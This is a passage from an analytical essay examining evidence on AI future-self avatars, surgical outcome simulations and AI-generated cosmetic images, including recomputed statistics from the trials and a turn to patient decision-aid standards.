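That reason is humane, but the prompts leave out information a person needs. Under them, a future self who had gone into currency trading would look back on thirty good years, although most amateur currency traders lose money. Adding a second happy future doesn't fix this. Suppose option A works out for 80% of those who try it and option B for 20%, and both are equally pleasant when they do. The two avatars would be equally content, and the user wouldn't learn the main difference between the options, which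 is their chance of working out.

The researchers acknowledge this limit, calling the avatars "simulations, not prophecies" and recommending that such systems tell users so. But users can't tell from that disclosure which of the two futures is the unlikely one.

### What the trial found

Poonsiriwong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups. The first group (38 people) met only a future self who had taken option A, the second (39) met only one who had taken option B, and the third (38) met both. The fourth (40) met both and also a third future self, who had taken an option the system invented. For someone choosing between medicine and engineering who had mentioned a love of teaching, the invented option might be a professorship in bioengineering. The control group (37) thought the decision over in their usual way for as long as they needed.

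The counts in the table are the whole numbers of people that best fit the published percentages. The last column gives the *p*-values recomputed from those counts.

| Future selves met | Outcome | With avatars | Control group | Reported *p* | Recomputed *p* (one-sided; two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Moved to A | 7 of 38 (18.4%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 0.068 | 0.165; 0.31 |
| B only | Moved to B | 6 of 39 (15.4%) | 2 of 37 (5.3% in the paper) | 0.054 | 0.149; 0.26 |
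| A and B | Moved to A or B | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) | 0.015 | 0.015; 0.026 |
| A, B and the invented option | Chose the third option | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 0.019 | 0.019; 0.030 |

Of the 13 people who changed their minds after meeting both selves, eight moved to A and five to B.

Talking to a future self did not change people's decisional conflict (how uncertain and torn they felt), sense of agency or future self-continuity significantly more than a few minutes of ordinary reflection did. Future self-continuity rose by 0.36 points in the control group and by 0.32 to 0.51 points in the avatar groups, so the cloned voice and animated face added little or nothing on this measure.

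### Redoing the statistics

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared the groups with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the real one if the avatars had no effect. Take the invented option. Nine people chose a third path, eight of the 40 who met three avatars and one of the 37 controls. If the avatars had no effect, every set of nine among the 77 people was equally likely to be the nine who did so. The chance of finding at most one control among them is

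(C(40, 9) + 37 × C(40, 8)) / C(77, 9) ≈ 0.019,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from *n*. This *p*-value is one-sided because it counts only splits that favour the avatars. A two-sided test, the more usual choice, adds the equally unlikely splits in the other direction and gives 0.030. The researchers don't describe their tests as one-sided, but the 0.019 and the 0.015 match one-sided values. Both results stay under the conventional 0.05 threshold either way.

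The results for a single avatar are weaker than reported. The second version of *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, posted on 8 December 2025, three days after the first, gives a p-value of 0.068. But 7 of 38 participants moved to option A, against 3 of 37 in the comparison group, which gives a p-value of 0.165 (one-sided) or 0.31 (two-sided). The researchers may have left out people who already leaned towards A and so couldn't move to it. About 56% of all participants leaned that way at the start. If the share was the same in each group, leaving them out gives roughly 7 of 17 against 3 of 16, and the one-sided p-value is still 0.15.

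The control figure for option B also differs between passages, at 5.3% in one and 2.7% in another. Only 2.7%, which is one person, adds up with the other control figures. Using one person instead of two gives *p*-values of 0.062 and 0.11.

The abstract's claim that single avatars "significantly increased" shifts towards the option shown is too strong, because neither result was significant at the 0.05 level in the paper's own figures. The avatars may still have had an effect. In both groups the shift was at least twice as common as among the controls, which is the direction that the experiments on imagining one option would predict, but groups of fewer than forty are too small to rule out chance as the explanation for a difference of ten percentage points.

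The two stronger results are also fragile. The paper reports five of these comparisons with the control group. A standard correction for five tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and none of the five meets it. The "seven-fold" increase in people taking a third option is also based on only one control participant who took one. If one more had done so, the increase would have been under four-fold and the one-sided *p*-value would have risen to 0.057.

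Comparing the group that saw only A with the group that saw only B gives a rough estimate of pull. This assumes that both groups started with the same leanings, and that people moved away from their avatar's option as often as controls moved in that direction. On those assumptions, the share choosing A would be about 23 percentage points higher after meeting the A self than after meeting the B self, with a margin of error of around 20 points either way. If the true figure is near the middle of that range, whoever decides which future self a young person meets has a lot of influence over that person's choice.

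### The invented option

The result that drew the most attention was that 20% of participants chose an option the system had generated. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read this as evidence that generated future selves can widen people's choices by presenting paths they "may not have independently considered".

But the control group never heard the invented option. Science News reports that the researchers asked controls only whether they would choose a path they hadn't considered before. A person torn between medicine and engineering had to come up with bioengineering on their own, whereas people in the avatar group heard a specific proposal based on their stated values. A careers adviser could have made the same proposal in one sentence, without showing them an aged face or using a cloned voice, and some people would presumably have said yes.

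The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of the avatar. Adding a group that read the invented option as a line of text, then thought about it for as long as the avatar conversations lasted, could have separated them. The thinking time should match because people in Enz and Tamir's studies tended to choose the options they had spent longer imagining. In this trial, every avatar conversation took at least seven minutes, while controls could click on as soon as they liked.

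Simon van Baal, a decision scientist at the University of Leeds, told Science News that an invented career may attract people because it is new and shiny, just as companies can use novelty to lure customers to inferior products. He also wished the controls had talked to a living person, since that is how people usually work through a hard decision.

Human advisers are imperfect too. Friends often think alike, and the behavioural scientist Adrian Camilleri told Science News that AI tools may offer more unusual advice. But in his preliminary research, a chatbot advised hypothetical people on higher incomes to dream big and those on lower incomes to take fewer risks and aim for short-term stability. A system that invents options from a user's life story could similarly suggest a professorship to one student and a safe clerical job to another with the same talents, and neither would see the other's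 suggestion.

### Whether anyone chose better

Poonsiriwong and colleagues recorded participants' preferences at the end of a 30-to-40-minute session. They did not follow anyone up, which they list as a limitation, so nobody knows who applied to medical school, who dropped out or who was glad of the choice. UCLA Anderson Review's account, *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self Grow More Vivid*, less cautiously concludes that the method can "improve consequential decision-making".

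Some of the new preferences may not have lasted a week. Participants who changed their minds reported weaker intentions to act than those who didn't. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that these participants had recognised a better option but not yet committed to it. The participants may equally have been less sure of a preference formed minutes earlier.

UCLA Anderson Review also takes the 34% who changed their minds after meeting both selves as a sign that seeing two futures helped people weigh trade-offs. It may have, but people would also change their minds if one avatar told a better story or if they remembered the last one best. The changes are an improvement overall only if more people moved to a better option than to a worse one. The researchers didn't ask participants, before and after the meetings, how likely they thought they were to finish each degree or stay in each job, so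 the trial can't show whether the avatars informed anyone.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated the avatars' logical assessment of how life had gone at 5.85 and their account of its meaning at 5.70, compared with 5.33 for visual realism and 5.01 for emotional content. (UCLA Anderson Review gives different figures and puts visual realism last.) But the logical assessment was invented, even if a remark about 15 published papers sounds like evidence.

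The philosopher Ruth Chang doubts that a longer study could always reveal which option was better. She told Science News that a choice is often hard because neither option is better overall, yet they lead to very different lives, though people assume the difficulty is a lack of information. She calls such options "on a par". Chang is developing her own chatbot, which takes users through hours of exercises on whether their choice is truly hard, how each option might go well or badly, and whether they can commit to one. If she is right, a follow-up study might find no difference in average satisfaction between the would-be doctors and the would-be engineers, but it could still show whether people had known what to expect.

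### One possible career or six

Many of the same researchers used a second system in an experiment that focused on the number of futures. In *Possible You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues had a chatbot interview people about their interests, then generated portraits of them in six careers, three that the user had named and three that the system inferred from their answers. Each portrait came with a first-person story that combined the user's details with data from sources such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

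The paper's example is an 18-year-old who likes exploring and cooking and names astronaut as a possible career. The system generates an older self who trained hard, joined a space agency and has walked in space. The older self also describes the hardest part of the job, which is more than the 2025 avatars promised, but the difficulty it describes is adapting to weightlessness and isolation. Nearly everyone who wants to be an astronaut has a harder time getting accepted, because space agencies turn most of them down.

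The 209 participants, aged 18 to 24, saw either six careers or one. Some saw versions of themselves in those careers, and others read impersonal, third-person descriptions. A control group browsed the Bureau's website. According to the abstract that Pataranutaporn and colleagues published on the conference website, seeing several selves expanded people's sense of possibility, while seeing a single self "fostered deeper commitment".

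The full paper supports only part of this. People who saw several careers felt closer to their future selves afterward than the control group did (*p* = 0.025), but that isn't the same as considering more careers. The comparison also pooled people who had seen six versions of themselves with people who had read six impersonal descriptions, so the difference can't be attributed to the future selves alone. Commitment was slightly higher than in the control group after one career and slightly lower after six, but neither difference was close to significant (*p* = 0.43 and 0.22). The full paper describes the effect on commitment as a trend that needs further study.

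The most consistent finding was that participants who found the material more authentic were more committed to a career and more hopeful afterwards. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that the effect may run the other way, since people who already feel close to their future may find pictures of it more convincing. They still advise designers to aim for futures that feel plausible and authentic. This advice is risky unless designers also check the futures against what happens to real people. If realism does strengthen commitment, it would do so for an unlikely career, such as astronaut, as much as for a common one, such as accountant.

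### Whether anyone can know beforehand

Suppose a developer fixed all of this, tying each future self to records of real careers and showing failures as often as they occur. The office worker could then meet herself as a contented nurse, an exhausted one and one who quit. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale University, gives a reason to think she would still be missing something. The argument of Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) runs roughly as follows:

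1. To choose rationally by what each life would be like for her, a person has to estimate how good each possible life would be and weigh it by its probability.
2. She can't estimate how good a life would be for her, in this sense, unless she knows what living it would be like.
3. Some experiences are so unlike anything she has known that she can learn what they are like only by having them. Paul's best-known example is having a first child.
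4. She therefore can't choose rationally about those experiences in this way.

Paul adds that such experiences can change what a person cares about. Someone who now values free evenings may, after ten years on a ward, value being useful to strangers. Even a perfect forecast of her future satisfaction would be based on the values she would hold by then.

If the third premise is true of nursing, better graphics won't help, because watching a film of a night shift is not the same as working one. But the premise may be only partly true of nursing. The office worker has been tired and has visited people in hospital, so she can imagine some of the job, but she may never have been responsible for a dying patient.

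Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa make a strong case against the second premise in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015). They argue that a person can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Suppose that, of 100 people like the office worker who retrained, 50 rate their lives at 8 out of 10, 30 at 6 and 20 at 3. Her expected rating is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.4. If similar people who stayed in their office jobs average 5.5, she has a reason to retrain that doesn't depend on imagining the new work. The colostomy research gives this some support, since physicians who had never had a colostomy rated life with one much as their patients did.

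Paul answers that a person who decides this way has based a very personal choice on statistics about strangers and set aside her own view of what her life should be. That is a real loss, but it doesn't make the choice irrational, and people accept it whenever they take advice from someone more experienced. The change in values is harder to deal with. The 100 nurses gave their ratings after nursing had changed them, and the office worker can't learn from an average how far to defer to a person she has not yet become. A future-self avatar with her face and voice can make that person seem familiar, but the values it expresses come from a prompt. The reply to Paul depends on ratings from people who did retrain, including the 20 who regret it.

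## Seeing the result before surgery: a cancer-clinic trial and cosmetic patients' AI images

Surgery is one of the few fields where researchers can compare a preview with what happened. When an operation changes how someone looks, the result is visible within months and can be photographed, whereas it will take decades to find out whether a future-self avatar was right about a career. Surgeons have long shown patients simulated results, but most studies have examined whether patients liked the pictures, not whether the pictures were accurate.

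### The Royal Marsden trial

Breast-conserving surgery removes a tumour and leaves the rest of the breast, and is usually followed by radiotherapy. It can change the breast's shape, and surgeons normally describe the likely changes only in words. Some clinics show photographs of earlier patients before more complex operations, but women have said that the photographs don't always help them picture themselves, and some found them awkward to look at. A patient steering group suggested studying simulation.

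In *Three-dimensional simulation of aesthetic outcome from breast-conserving surgery* (2021), Godden, Micha and colleagues tested the idea at the Royal Marsden, a British cancer hospital. They randomly assigned 117 women who were about to have the operation to three groups. Every woman had a 3D photograph taken and heard the same standard description of the likely changes. One group of 41 received nothing more. Another 39 also saw photographs of other women after similar treatment, matched for age, body mass index, breast volume and tumour location. The remaining 37 were assigned to see a 3D simulation of their own body after surgery, but the software failed for one of them.

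Each woman then went into a private room and marked a line to show how confident she was that she knew how her breasts were likely to look after treatment. She handed back her answer in a sealed envelope.

| What the women received | Median confidence (out of 10) | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.2 | 2.6 to 7.8 |
| Description and photographs of other women | 8.0 | 5.7 to 8.7 |
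| Description and simulation of their own body | 8.9 | 8.2 to 9.5 |

The simulation group was 3.7 points above the group that only heard a description. That is a large difference, but most of it may have come from seeing any picture at all. The photographs group was 2.8 points above the description group, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.061). The simulation group was 0.9 points above the photographs group (*p* = 0.012), but Godden and colleagues had decided beforehand that only a difference of 1.5 points or more would matter clinically. The women in the photographs group were also older, with an average age of 64 against 58 and 55 in the other two groups, which makes the results harder to compare.

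All the women in the trial were already planning the operation, so it measured how prepared they felt rather than what they chose. The confidence question also had no right answer to check against, so a woman who marked 9 could still be wrong.

### The same adjustment for everyone

The woman's present shape was the only thing in the simulation specific to her. The team started from 3D measurements of 200 earlier patients, left out the 65 with the best and worst results, and averaged the change among the other 135. No software existed for simulating this operation, so they used the breast-lift function of a cosmetic-surgery program. The function shortened the distance between the nipple and the notch above the breastbone by 5%, moved the nipple sideways and added a scar around the areola.

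The software used no generative AI, and nobody entered the tumour's size or position or the surgeon's plan. It made the same adjustment for every woman, including the third or so who had a more complex operation that reshapes the breast. Before showing the image, the researchers stressed that it depicted an average and that a woman's own result might be better or worse.

The team chose to show only the middle outcome. That is about as honest as a single image can be, but it still hides how much results vary. If the women in the trial fared like the 200 earlier patients, about a third of them would end up with the kind of result that the team left out. We can't tell exactly how overconfident the women were, or whether they were overconfident at all, because a confidence score of 8.9 is not a probability. Still, a standard adjustment hardly seems to justify so much certainty about one's own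 body. Godden and colleagues suggest using simulations alongside photographs of other women, so that patients see a range of outcomes.

### One year later

*Preoperative three-dimensional simulation of the breast appearance after wide local excision* (Godden, Micha and colleagues, 2024) reports the follow-up a year after surgery. Of the 106 women who were still eligible, 78 came back. They rated how well the information they had received before the operation reflected how their breasts now looked. The three groups did not differ significantly in these ratings (*p* = 0.40), or in satisfaction with their breasts (*p* = 0.70), satisfaction with the information (*p* = 0.76) or psychological and social wellbeing (*p* = 0.81).

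Godden and colleagues conclude that the simulation "does not set unrealistic expectations". Their findings give this some support. If the image had badly misled women, those who saw it should have reported that the result matched their expectations less well, and perhaps more disappointment, but the researchers found no sign of either. The image was also unlikely to raise anyone's hopes too high, because it showed a middling result and came with a warning.

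The same results could also mean that the simulation raised women's confidence without making their expectations more accurate. Before surgery, the women who had seen it were far more confident than those who had only heard a description. If the simulation had taught them how they would look, they should have reported a better match a year later, but the trial found no sign of that either.

Both interpretations are uncertain, partly because the one-year question is a weak test. Women had to compare their present appearance with information they had received a year earlier, and they may have remembered that information as more accurate than it was. In a better test, each woman would adjust a 3D model before surgery until it showed what she expected, and researchers would compare her model with a scan taken a year after surgery. Godden and colleagues planned to compare the simulations with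 one-year scans, which would measure the accuracy of the simulations but not of the women's expectations.

The other problem is the size of the sample. A *p*-value of 0.40 doesn't show that the groups are the same. With 78 women, each group had about 26. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that confidence scores would have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If the one-year ratings varied by the same amount, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be

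1.96 × 2.0 × √(1/26 + 1/26) ≈ 1.1 points.

Even if two groups had identical averages, a true difference of about a point in either direction would remain plausible. If the true difference were 1.5 points, the difference in confidence that the researchers considered clinically important, a comparison of two groups would miss it about four times in ten under the strict threshold they used in planning.

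Satisfaction is even harder to measure precisely. *Patient Perspective on Preoperative Simulation in Plastic Surgery* (El Sewify, Gorgy and colleagues, 2026) combined breast-surgery studies in which satisfaction scores after surgery had a standard deviation of about 17 points out of 100. With groups of 26, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 9 points. To show that a simulation does no harm, researchers would have to name the largest difference they consider harmless and show that the whole margin of error falls within that limit, which would take several times as many women. It would also help to know why 28 eligible women didn't come back, since those who were disappointed may have been more or less willing to return.

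If a woman is going to have the operation anyway, being more confident about the result than the preview's accuracy justifies may comfort her and do no harm. It matters more if she is still deciding. Godden and colleagues report interest in using simulation to help women choose between conserving the breast and removing and reconstructing it. A woman who is too sure how one of those operations will turn out could easily give that option too much weight.

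### Pictures that pass for real

Cosmetic surgeons adopted simulation long before cancer surgeons did. In one survey that Godden and colleagues cite, 63% of the members of an American association of facial plastic surgeons used it when discussing rhinoplasty (surgery to reshape the nose). Traditionally, the surgeon alters the patient's photograph by hand or with 3D software, but AI systems can now generate the altered image automatically.

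In *Turn Your Vision into Reality*, Knoedler, Alfertshofer and colleagues (2024) built such a system from before-and-after photographs of 3,030 rhinoplasty patients on RealSelf, a website about cosmetic procedures. They used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns a "before" photograph into an "after" image, and the other is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. As the second network improves, the first has to produce more convincing images to pass as real.

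The researchers then recruited 101 people online. Each saw 30 sets of pictures showing a patient's profile before surgery, the real result and the generated one, and had to say which result came from AI. They were right 52.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that the images were realistic, at least to laypeople looking at small profile pictures. Knoedler and colleagues note that paid online participants may have rushed, and anyone who clicks at random scores 50%, which makes the images seem more realistic than they are. The result doesn't show that the generated nose matched the patient's actual result. Raters might never catch a system that gave every patient with a bump on the nose the same believable straight profile, yet it would be wrong for every patient whose surgeon left part of the bump or who healed unevenly.

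To test accuracy, the researchers would need to measure how much the generated nose differed from the real one. They could have done this with the 455 pairs of photographs they had kept out of the network's training. They say the network produces average results rather than individual ones, and they recommend comparing its images with actual outcomes in future. That average may also be better than the true average, because people with good results are probably more willing to have their photographs online.

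An AI-generated smile can look realistic without being based on any clinical information. For *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes*, researchers in Brazil gave an image generator the prompt "Make a realistic perfect smile". Both professionals and laypeople had difficulty telling the results from photographs of real treatment. The prompt asked for perfection but included no information about what an orthodontist could do with a particular set of teeth.

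### How close the pictures come

Measurements of accuracy have given less favorable results. In *Three-Dimensional Simulation Accuracy and Patient Satisfaction With Rhinoplasty*, Yamamichi, Nakanishi and Chen (2025) studied 38 patients who had seen a 3D simulation made with Crisalix, a commercial program. They measured each nose before surgery, in the simulation, and at least six months after the operation.

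In the table below, the first two columns of figures show average changes from the nose before surgery. The last two, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, show the typical error for an individual patient (the square root of the average squared error), first for the simulation and then for a forecast of no change.

| Measurement | Change in the simulation | Change after surgery | Typical error of the simulation | Typical error of assuming no change |
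|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the nose | +1.0 mm | +0.7 mm | 1.7 mm | 1.7 mm |
| Projection of the tip | +1.5 mm | +0.8 mm | 1.7 mm | 1.9 mm |
| Width at the nostrils | −0.3 mm | −0.1 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm |
| Angle between nose and upper lip | −1.2° | −0.5° | 4.4° | 4.8° |
| Angle between forehead and nose | −1.5° | +0.1° | 3.6° | 3.4° |

The simulation showed a larger average change than the surgery delivered on all five measurements. The differences were statistically significant for tip projection and the angle between the forehead and nose. The simulated tip stood out 1.5 mm further, and surgery achieved about half of that increase.

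The last two columns are more surprising, because they show that the simulation was barely better than the patient's existing nose as a guide to these five measurements. The comparison has limits. The 3D models came from ordinary photographs, and any measurement noise adds to both kinds of error. The simulations also reflected what the patient wanted, so they were partly goals. And people judge a nose by more than five measurements. When patients compared the simulation with their real result side by side, they rated the resemblance 72 out of 100 on average, and surgeons rated it 70.

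Yamamichi and colleagues emphasise a different result. Patients whose noses looked more like the simulation were more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.66, and the researchers take this as a sign that accurate simulations help align expectations with results. Satisfied patients may rate the resemblance more generously, but surgeons' ratings of the resemblance also correlated with satisfaction, at 0.62, which counts against that explanation. Another possibility is that good results make patients happy and also look like the simulation, because the simulation showed a good result. This fits well with the surgeons' ratings of how attractive the nose was, made without seeing any simulation, which correlated with patients' satisfaction at 0.71 and with patients' resemblance ratings at 0.75. Every patient in the study had seen a simulation, so it can't show whether seeing one made anybody more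 satisfied.

On a 100-point scale, the patients' satisfaction with their noses rose by 36 points after surgery, while satisfaction with the face as a whole rose by 15, social functioning by 7 and psychological functioning by 6. A simulated image of the nose shows a patient what will change most. If she expects the rest of her life to improve as much as her nose, she is making the focalism error, and even an accurate image would not correct it.

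In *Envisage*, Agarwal and Bhrany (2026) ran a larger test of generative models, using real before-and-after photographs of 211 rhinoplasty patients. Four AI systems each produced an "after" image from the "before" photograph, and face-recognition software scored how similar each image was to the patient's real result. The unedited "before" photograph scored 0.711 on average, higher than the images from any of the four systems. Envisage, the researchers' own system, scored 0.662, and the other three scored between 0.417 and 0.573.

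Agarwal and Bhrany reasonably blame the measure. Face-recognition software is trained to tell one person from another and largely ignores a slightly narrower nose, which occupies about 5% of the picture. They devised their own score for the edited region, which rates the "before" photograph at 0.30 and Envisage at 0.599. But when they pasted the patient's real postoperative nose into the "before" photograph, it scored only 0.546, so the score must partly reward something other than accuracy. They acknowledge this and explain that the score favours clean, idealised images and that the seams around the pasted nose interfere with the software. A surgeon on the team looked at six of the images and found them plausible but more symmetrical than surgery achieves.

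The system also determined which changes to make by measuring the "before" photograph, without information about the surgeon's plan or the cartilage under the skin. Agarwal and Bhrany therefore describe it as a way of visualising a goal, not a prediction for the patient.

Real results sometimes look better than the simulation. El Sewify and colleagues mention a study in which a panel compared surgeons' 3D simulations of noses with the real results, without knowing which was which, and rated 82.5% of the real results as better. Accuracy seems to depend on who made the image, with what software and for which patients. Research on AI tools is mostly at too early a stage to add much. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Facial Aesthetic Surgery* (Colceriu, Ifteni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies, 19 of which only tested whether an AI tool was feasible. One of the studies compared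 lip-lift images from DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator from 2022, with the real results of four patients. The difference was about 1.2 mm, which the researchers called subtle, but it is more than the average change in the tip of the nose in the rhinoplasty study above.

### A new nose and better skin

Someone who asks a general-purpose image editor to show them with a new nose may also get improvements they didn't ask for. Ilyosbekov (2026), in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, tested five current commercial editors, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1, on computer-generated faces. The prompts asked for a facelift or a rhinoplasty and told the editors not to smooth the skin, remove wrinkles or change anything else.

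Most of the editors still changed parts of the face that the request didn't cover. Ilyosbekov measured how much the colours changed in the requested area and in an area that should have stayed the same. For a facelift, the jaw and neck should change, but the forehead, brows and eyes should not. In four of the five editors, the published ratios imply that the upper face typically changed 62% to 86% as much as the jaw and neck did. The fifth, FLUX 3, avoided the problem by returning almost the same photograph.

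A patient looking at such an image can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the facelift and how much from the smoother forehead. If she credits the operation with all of it, she will expect too much from surgery, even if the image predicts her jawline exactly.

To fix this, the user's software can cut the edited region out of the AI image and paste it onto the original photograph. This reduced the typical colour change in the protected area from 3.14 units to 0.04 and kept most of the requested change. A clinic could easily do this, but a person typing a request into a chatbot at home probably won't. The method also corrects only the area around the edit. Ilyosbekov used no real patients and did not test whether a surgeon could produce the new nose or jaw.

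### What patients say about simulation

Patients like simulations. El Sewify and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of breast and facial surgery, with 1,333 patients in all, 970 of whom saw a simulation. Three of the figures for facial surgery concern decisions:

- 273 of 385 patients (70.9%) said the simulation made them feel more assured about having the operation, or made it easier to commit to it.
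- 39 of 75 (52.0%) were offered a change during the session that they had not considered before.
- 31 of those 39 (79.5%) adopted the change.

The 70.9% is less impressive than it looks, because at least some of these patients were comparing 3D simulation with 2D simulation, not with no simulation. The figure also doesn't show whether they should have felt more assured. By the definition used here, a simulation that informed people would make some keener on surgery and put others off. The studies counted the people simulation made keener, and a clinic has an obvious interest in that number. Knoedler and colleagues list higher "conversion rates" from clinic to operating room as a possible benefit of their network. *Preoperative Imaging and Online Photo Galleries*, by facial surgeons, describes imaging as a way to build trust so that patients can confidently make "a commitment to pursue surgical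 intervention".

The other two figures mean that 31 of 75 patients, or 41%, left with a different plan from the one they had in mind. They could well have received good advice. A surgeon may see that a patient's nose looks large only because the chin is small, and a simulation can show this quickly. It could also be salesmanship, if the change makes the operation bigger or more expensive. The percentages are consistent with both explanations. As with the invented option in the future-self trial, it is also unclear how many patients would have accepted the same suggestion if the surgeon had only described it.

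The review also compares patients who saw a simulation with patients who did not, but these comparisons are misleading. In breast surgery, satisfaction with the breasts after the operation averaged 75.0 out of 100 in the simulation group and 58.1 in the control group, but the mean ages were 37 and 56. Complications occurred in 4.1% of the simulation group (14 of 341) and 41.5% of the control group (17 of 41), a difference that seeing a simulation doesn't explain. Most likely, the simulation group were mostly younger women having cosmetic implants, and the control group were mostly older women having surgery for cancer.

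A difference like that could produce the whole gap in satisfaction. Suppose simulation has no effect, women who have cosmetic implants average 78 for satisfaction, and women who have cancer surgery average 58. If 85% of the simulation group had implants and everyone in the control group had cancer surgery, the simulation group would average 0.85 × 78 + 0.15 × 58 = 75 and the control group 58, which are almost exactly the review's figures.

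The scores before surgery suggest the same thing. The simulation group started at 35.1 and the control group at 49.6, as one would expect if the simulation group had come to the clinic because they disliked their breasts. El Sewify and colleagues warn that the studies vary too much for a formal comparison, but they still list the lower complication rate in their abstract among the results for simulation patients.

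Randomised trials avoid this problem, because chance decides who sees the simulation. The review included only two. It cites the Royal Marsden trial and one on breast reconstruction, in which simulation made patients more satisfied with the information they received before surgery (*p* = 0.021). So there is decent evidence that patients feel better informed, but the evidence that they are happier with the result comes mainly from comparisons like the one above.

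### Images patients make themselves

Until recently, surgeons made the simulations, but patients can now bring their own. In *How to Use AI Images Safely in a Consultation*, from the British Association of Aesthetic Plastic Surgeons (BAAPS), the association's president, Nora Nugent, reports that 15% of surgeons in a survey of its members had seen patients bring AI-generated images. That is a share of surgeons, not patients, so the practice may still be rare in Britain.

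Patients have long brought photographs of celebrities to cosmetic surgeons. Nugent argues that an AI image is different because it shows the patient's own face, which makes the result look achievable. Patients don't expect surgery to make them look like a film star, but a slightly better version of themselves seems a modest request. The surgeon Brian Pinsky says in the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *The AI face* that some patients don't realise the picture they have brought is artificial.

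The examples that reach the press are extreme. Landymore's *People Are Getting Plastic Surgery to Look More AI-Generated* retells two from Business Insider. One woman brought a New York dermatologist a ChatGPT image of herself with huge, doll-like eyes. Another, in her seventies, showed a Manhattan surgeon an AI-generated photograph of herself and asked to look like her granddaughter. Requests like these are easy to recognise as impossible. It is harder, at least for a patient, to see that the nose in an image is 2 mm narrower than their cartilage allows.

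In a survey from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston, people who had used AI image enhancers had higher expectations of plastic surgery (*p* < 0.001). They made up about two thirds of the respondents. Landymore describes them as patients, but the evidence is weaker than that. The 426 responses reported in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Image Enhancing Filters on Patient Expectations* (Taritsa, Foppiani and Escobar, 2025) came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and not from a clinic's patients.

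But the filter users had higher expectations of surgery overall. They were more confident that it would improve appearance and self-esteem, reduce scarring and avoid complications. Using a filter that smooths skin seems unlikely to make anyone think surgery is safe. A simpler explanation is that people who enjoy improving their photographs are also more enthusiastic about cosmetic procedures. If so, they might have expected just as much without the filters.

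Taritsa and colleagues also ran a comparison that could have separated the two explanations. Some participants saw AI-enhanced photographs of patients before surgery, and others saw the unenhanced photographs. All then saw the real, unedited results and judged how much surgery had improved the patient's appearance. Those who had seen the unenhanced photographs saw more improvement, as one would expect if enhanced images make real results disappointing. The abstract reports this difference as a finding, but it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.151). The participants were also judging strangers, not themselves. Nobody seems to have shown some patients an AI image of their own result before surgery, shown others none, and asked all of them to rate the real result a year later.

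The Royal Marsden trial comes closest to testing the surgeons' gloomiest prediction, and it gives some reason to doubt it. Karen Horton, a surgeon interviewed for the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *AI-supported plastic surgery planning*, says that once a patient sees a computer-generated image, "it becomes the expectation", even if the surgeon has explained that the result is impossible. At the Royal Marsden, women saw an image of their own body along with a warning, and a year later the researchers found no sign of extra disappointment. The most likely reason is that the image showed an average result. A chatbot asked to improve someone's face won't necessarily show an average result, and the patient can keep asking until one of the pictures is perfect, so we can't assume that the trial's finding applies to images patients make at home.

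Horton prefers to show photographs of real patients, including the healing scars and first-year swelling that AI images leave out. But surgeons choose which patients to put in the gallery, and the women at the Royal Marsden were, if anything, a little less confident after seeing photographs of others than after seeing images of themselves.

Nugent advises patients who bring AI images to bring the unedited photograph too, say exactly which feature of the AI version they like, and let the surgeon explain what their anatomy allows. The image then serves as "an illustration of a wish" that a patient may find hard to put into words. Colceriu and colleagues add that clinics making their own AI simulations should say so on the consent form and explain that the results are only probable. They also warn that such images could increase distress in people with body dysmorphic disorder, who are preoccupied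 with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice.

A patient who follows all of this advice still needs some numbers. Agarwal and Bhrany cite studies in which 5 to 15% of rhinoplasty patients had another operation to revise the first. A patient could ask for the surgeon's own revision rate, and ask to see some of the noses that were revised.

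## Medical decision aids and the dementia videos

A patient decision aid is a booklet, website or video that supplies much of what a single simulated image leaves out. It states the decision, lists the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them. Doctors use these aids when more than one option is medically reasonable. For example, a man with early prostate cancer might read how many of every 100 men like him are alive ten years after surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring alone, and how many have lasting incontinence. Two men can reasonably make different choices from the same figures if one minds incontinence more than the other.

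Researchers have spent more than twenty years writing standards for medical decision aids and testing the aids in trials, so those standards are a natural way to judge generated previews. They are hardest to apply to a two-minute film of a woman with advanced dementia, which seems to have changed what care about one in five viewers wanted for themselves.

### What the standards require

An international collaboration of researchers, health professionals and others writes the main rules for these tools, the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS). For its first checklist, IPDAS (2005), 122 people from 14 countries took part in two rounds of consultation. The checklist explains that decision aids "do not advise people to choose one option over another". Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, present the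 current version, on which 202 patients, policy makers, researchers and clinicians from 26 countries voted. It has 71 criteria:

- Seven *qualifying* criteria, which a tool must meet to count as a decision aid at all.
- Ten *essential* criteria, which reduce the risk of biased decisions. Three of them apply only to screening tests.
- 54 *enhancing* criteria, which are desirable but optional.

Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, give the wording in a policy brief. These are the criteria that matter most for previews:

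- **Balance** (essential). The aid must show "negative/positive features of options in a balanced manner", meaning "neutral, unbiased, non-directive, complete".
- **Evidence** (essential). The aid must use the "best available evidence that is, where possible, directly applicable" to the people using it, and give "complete citations to evidence selected".
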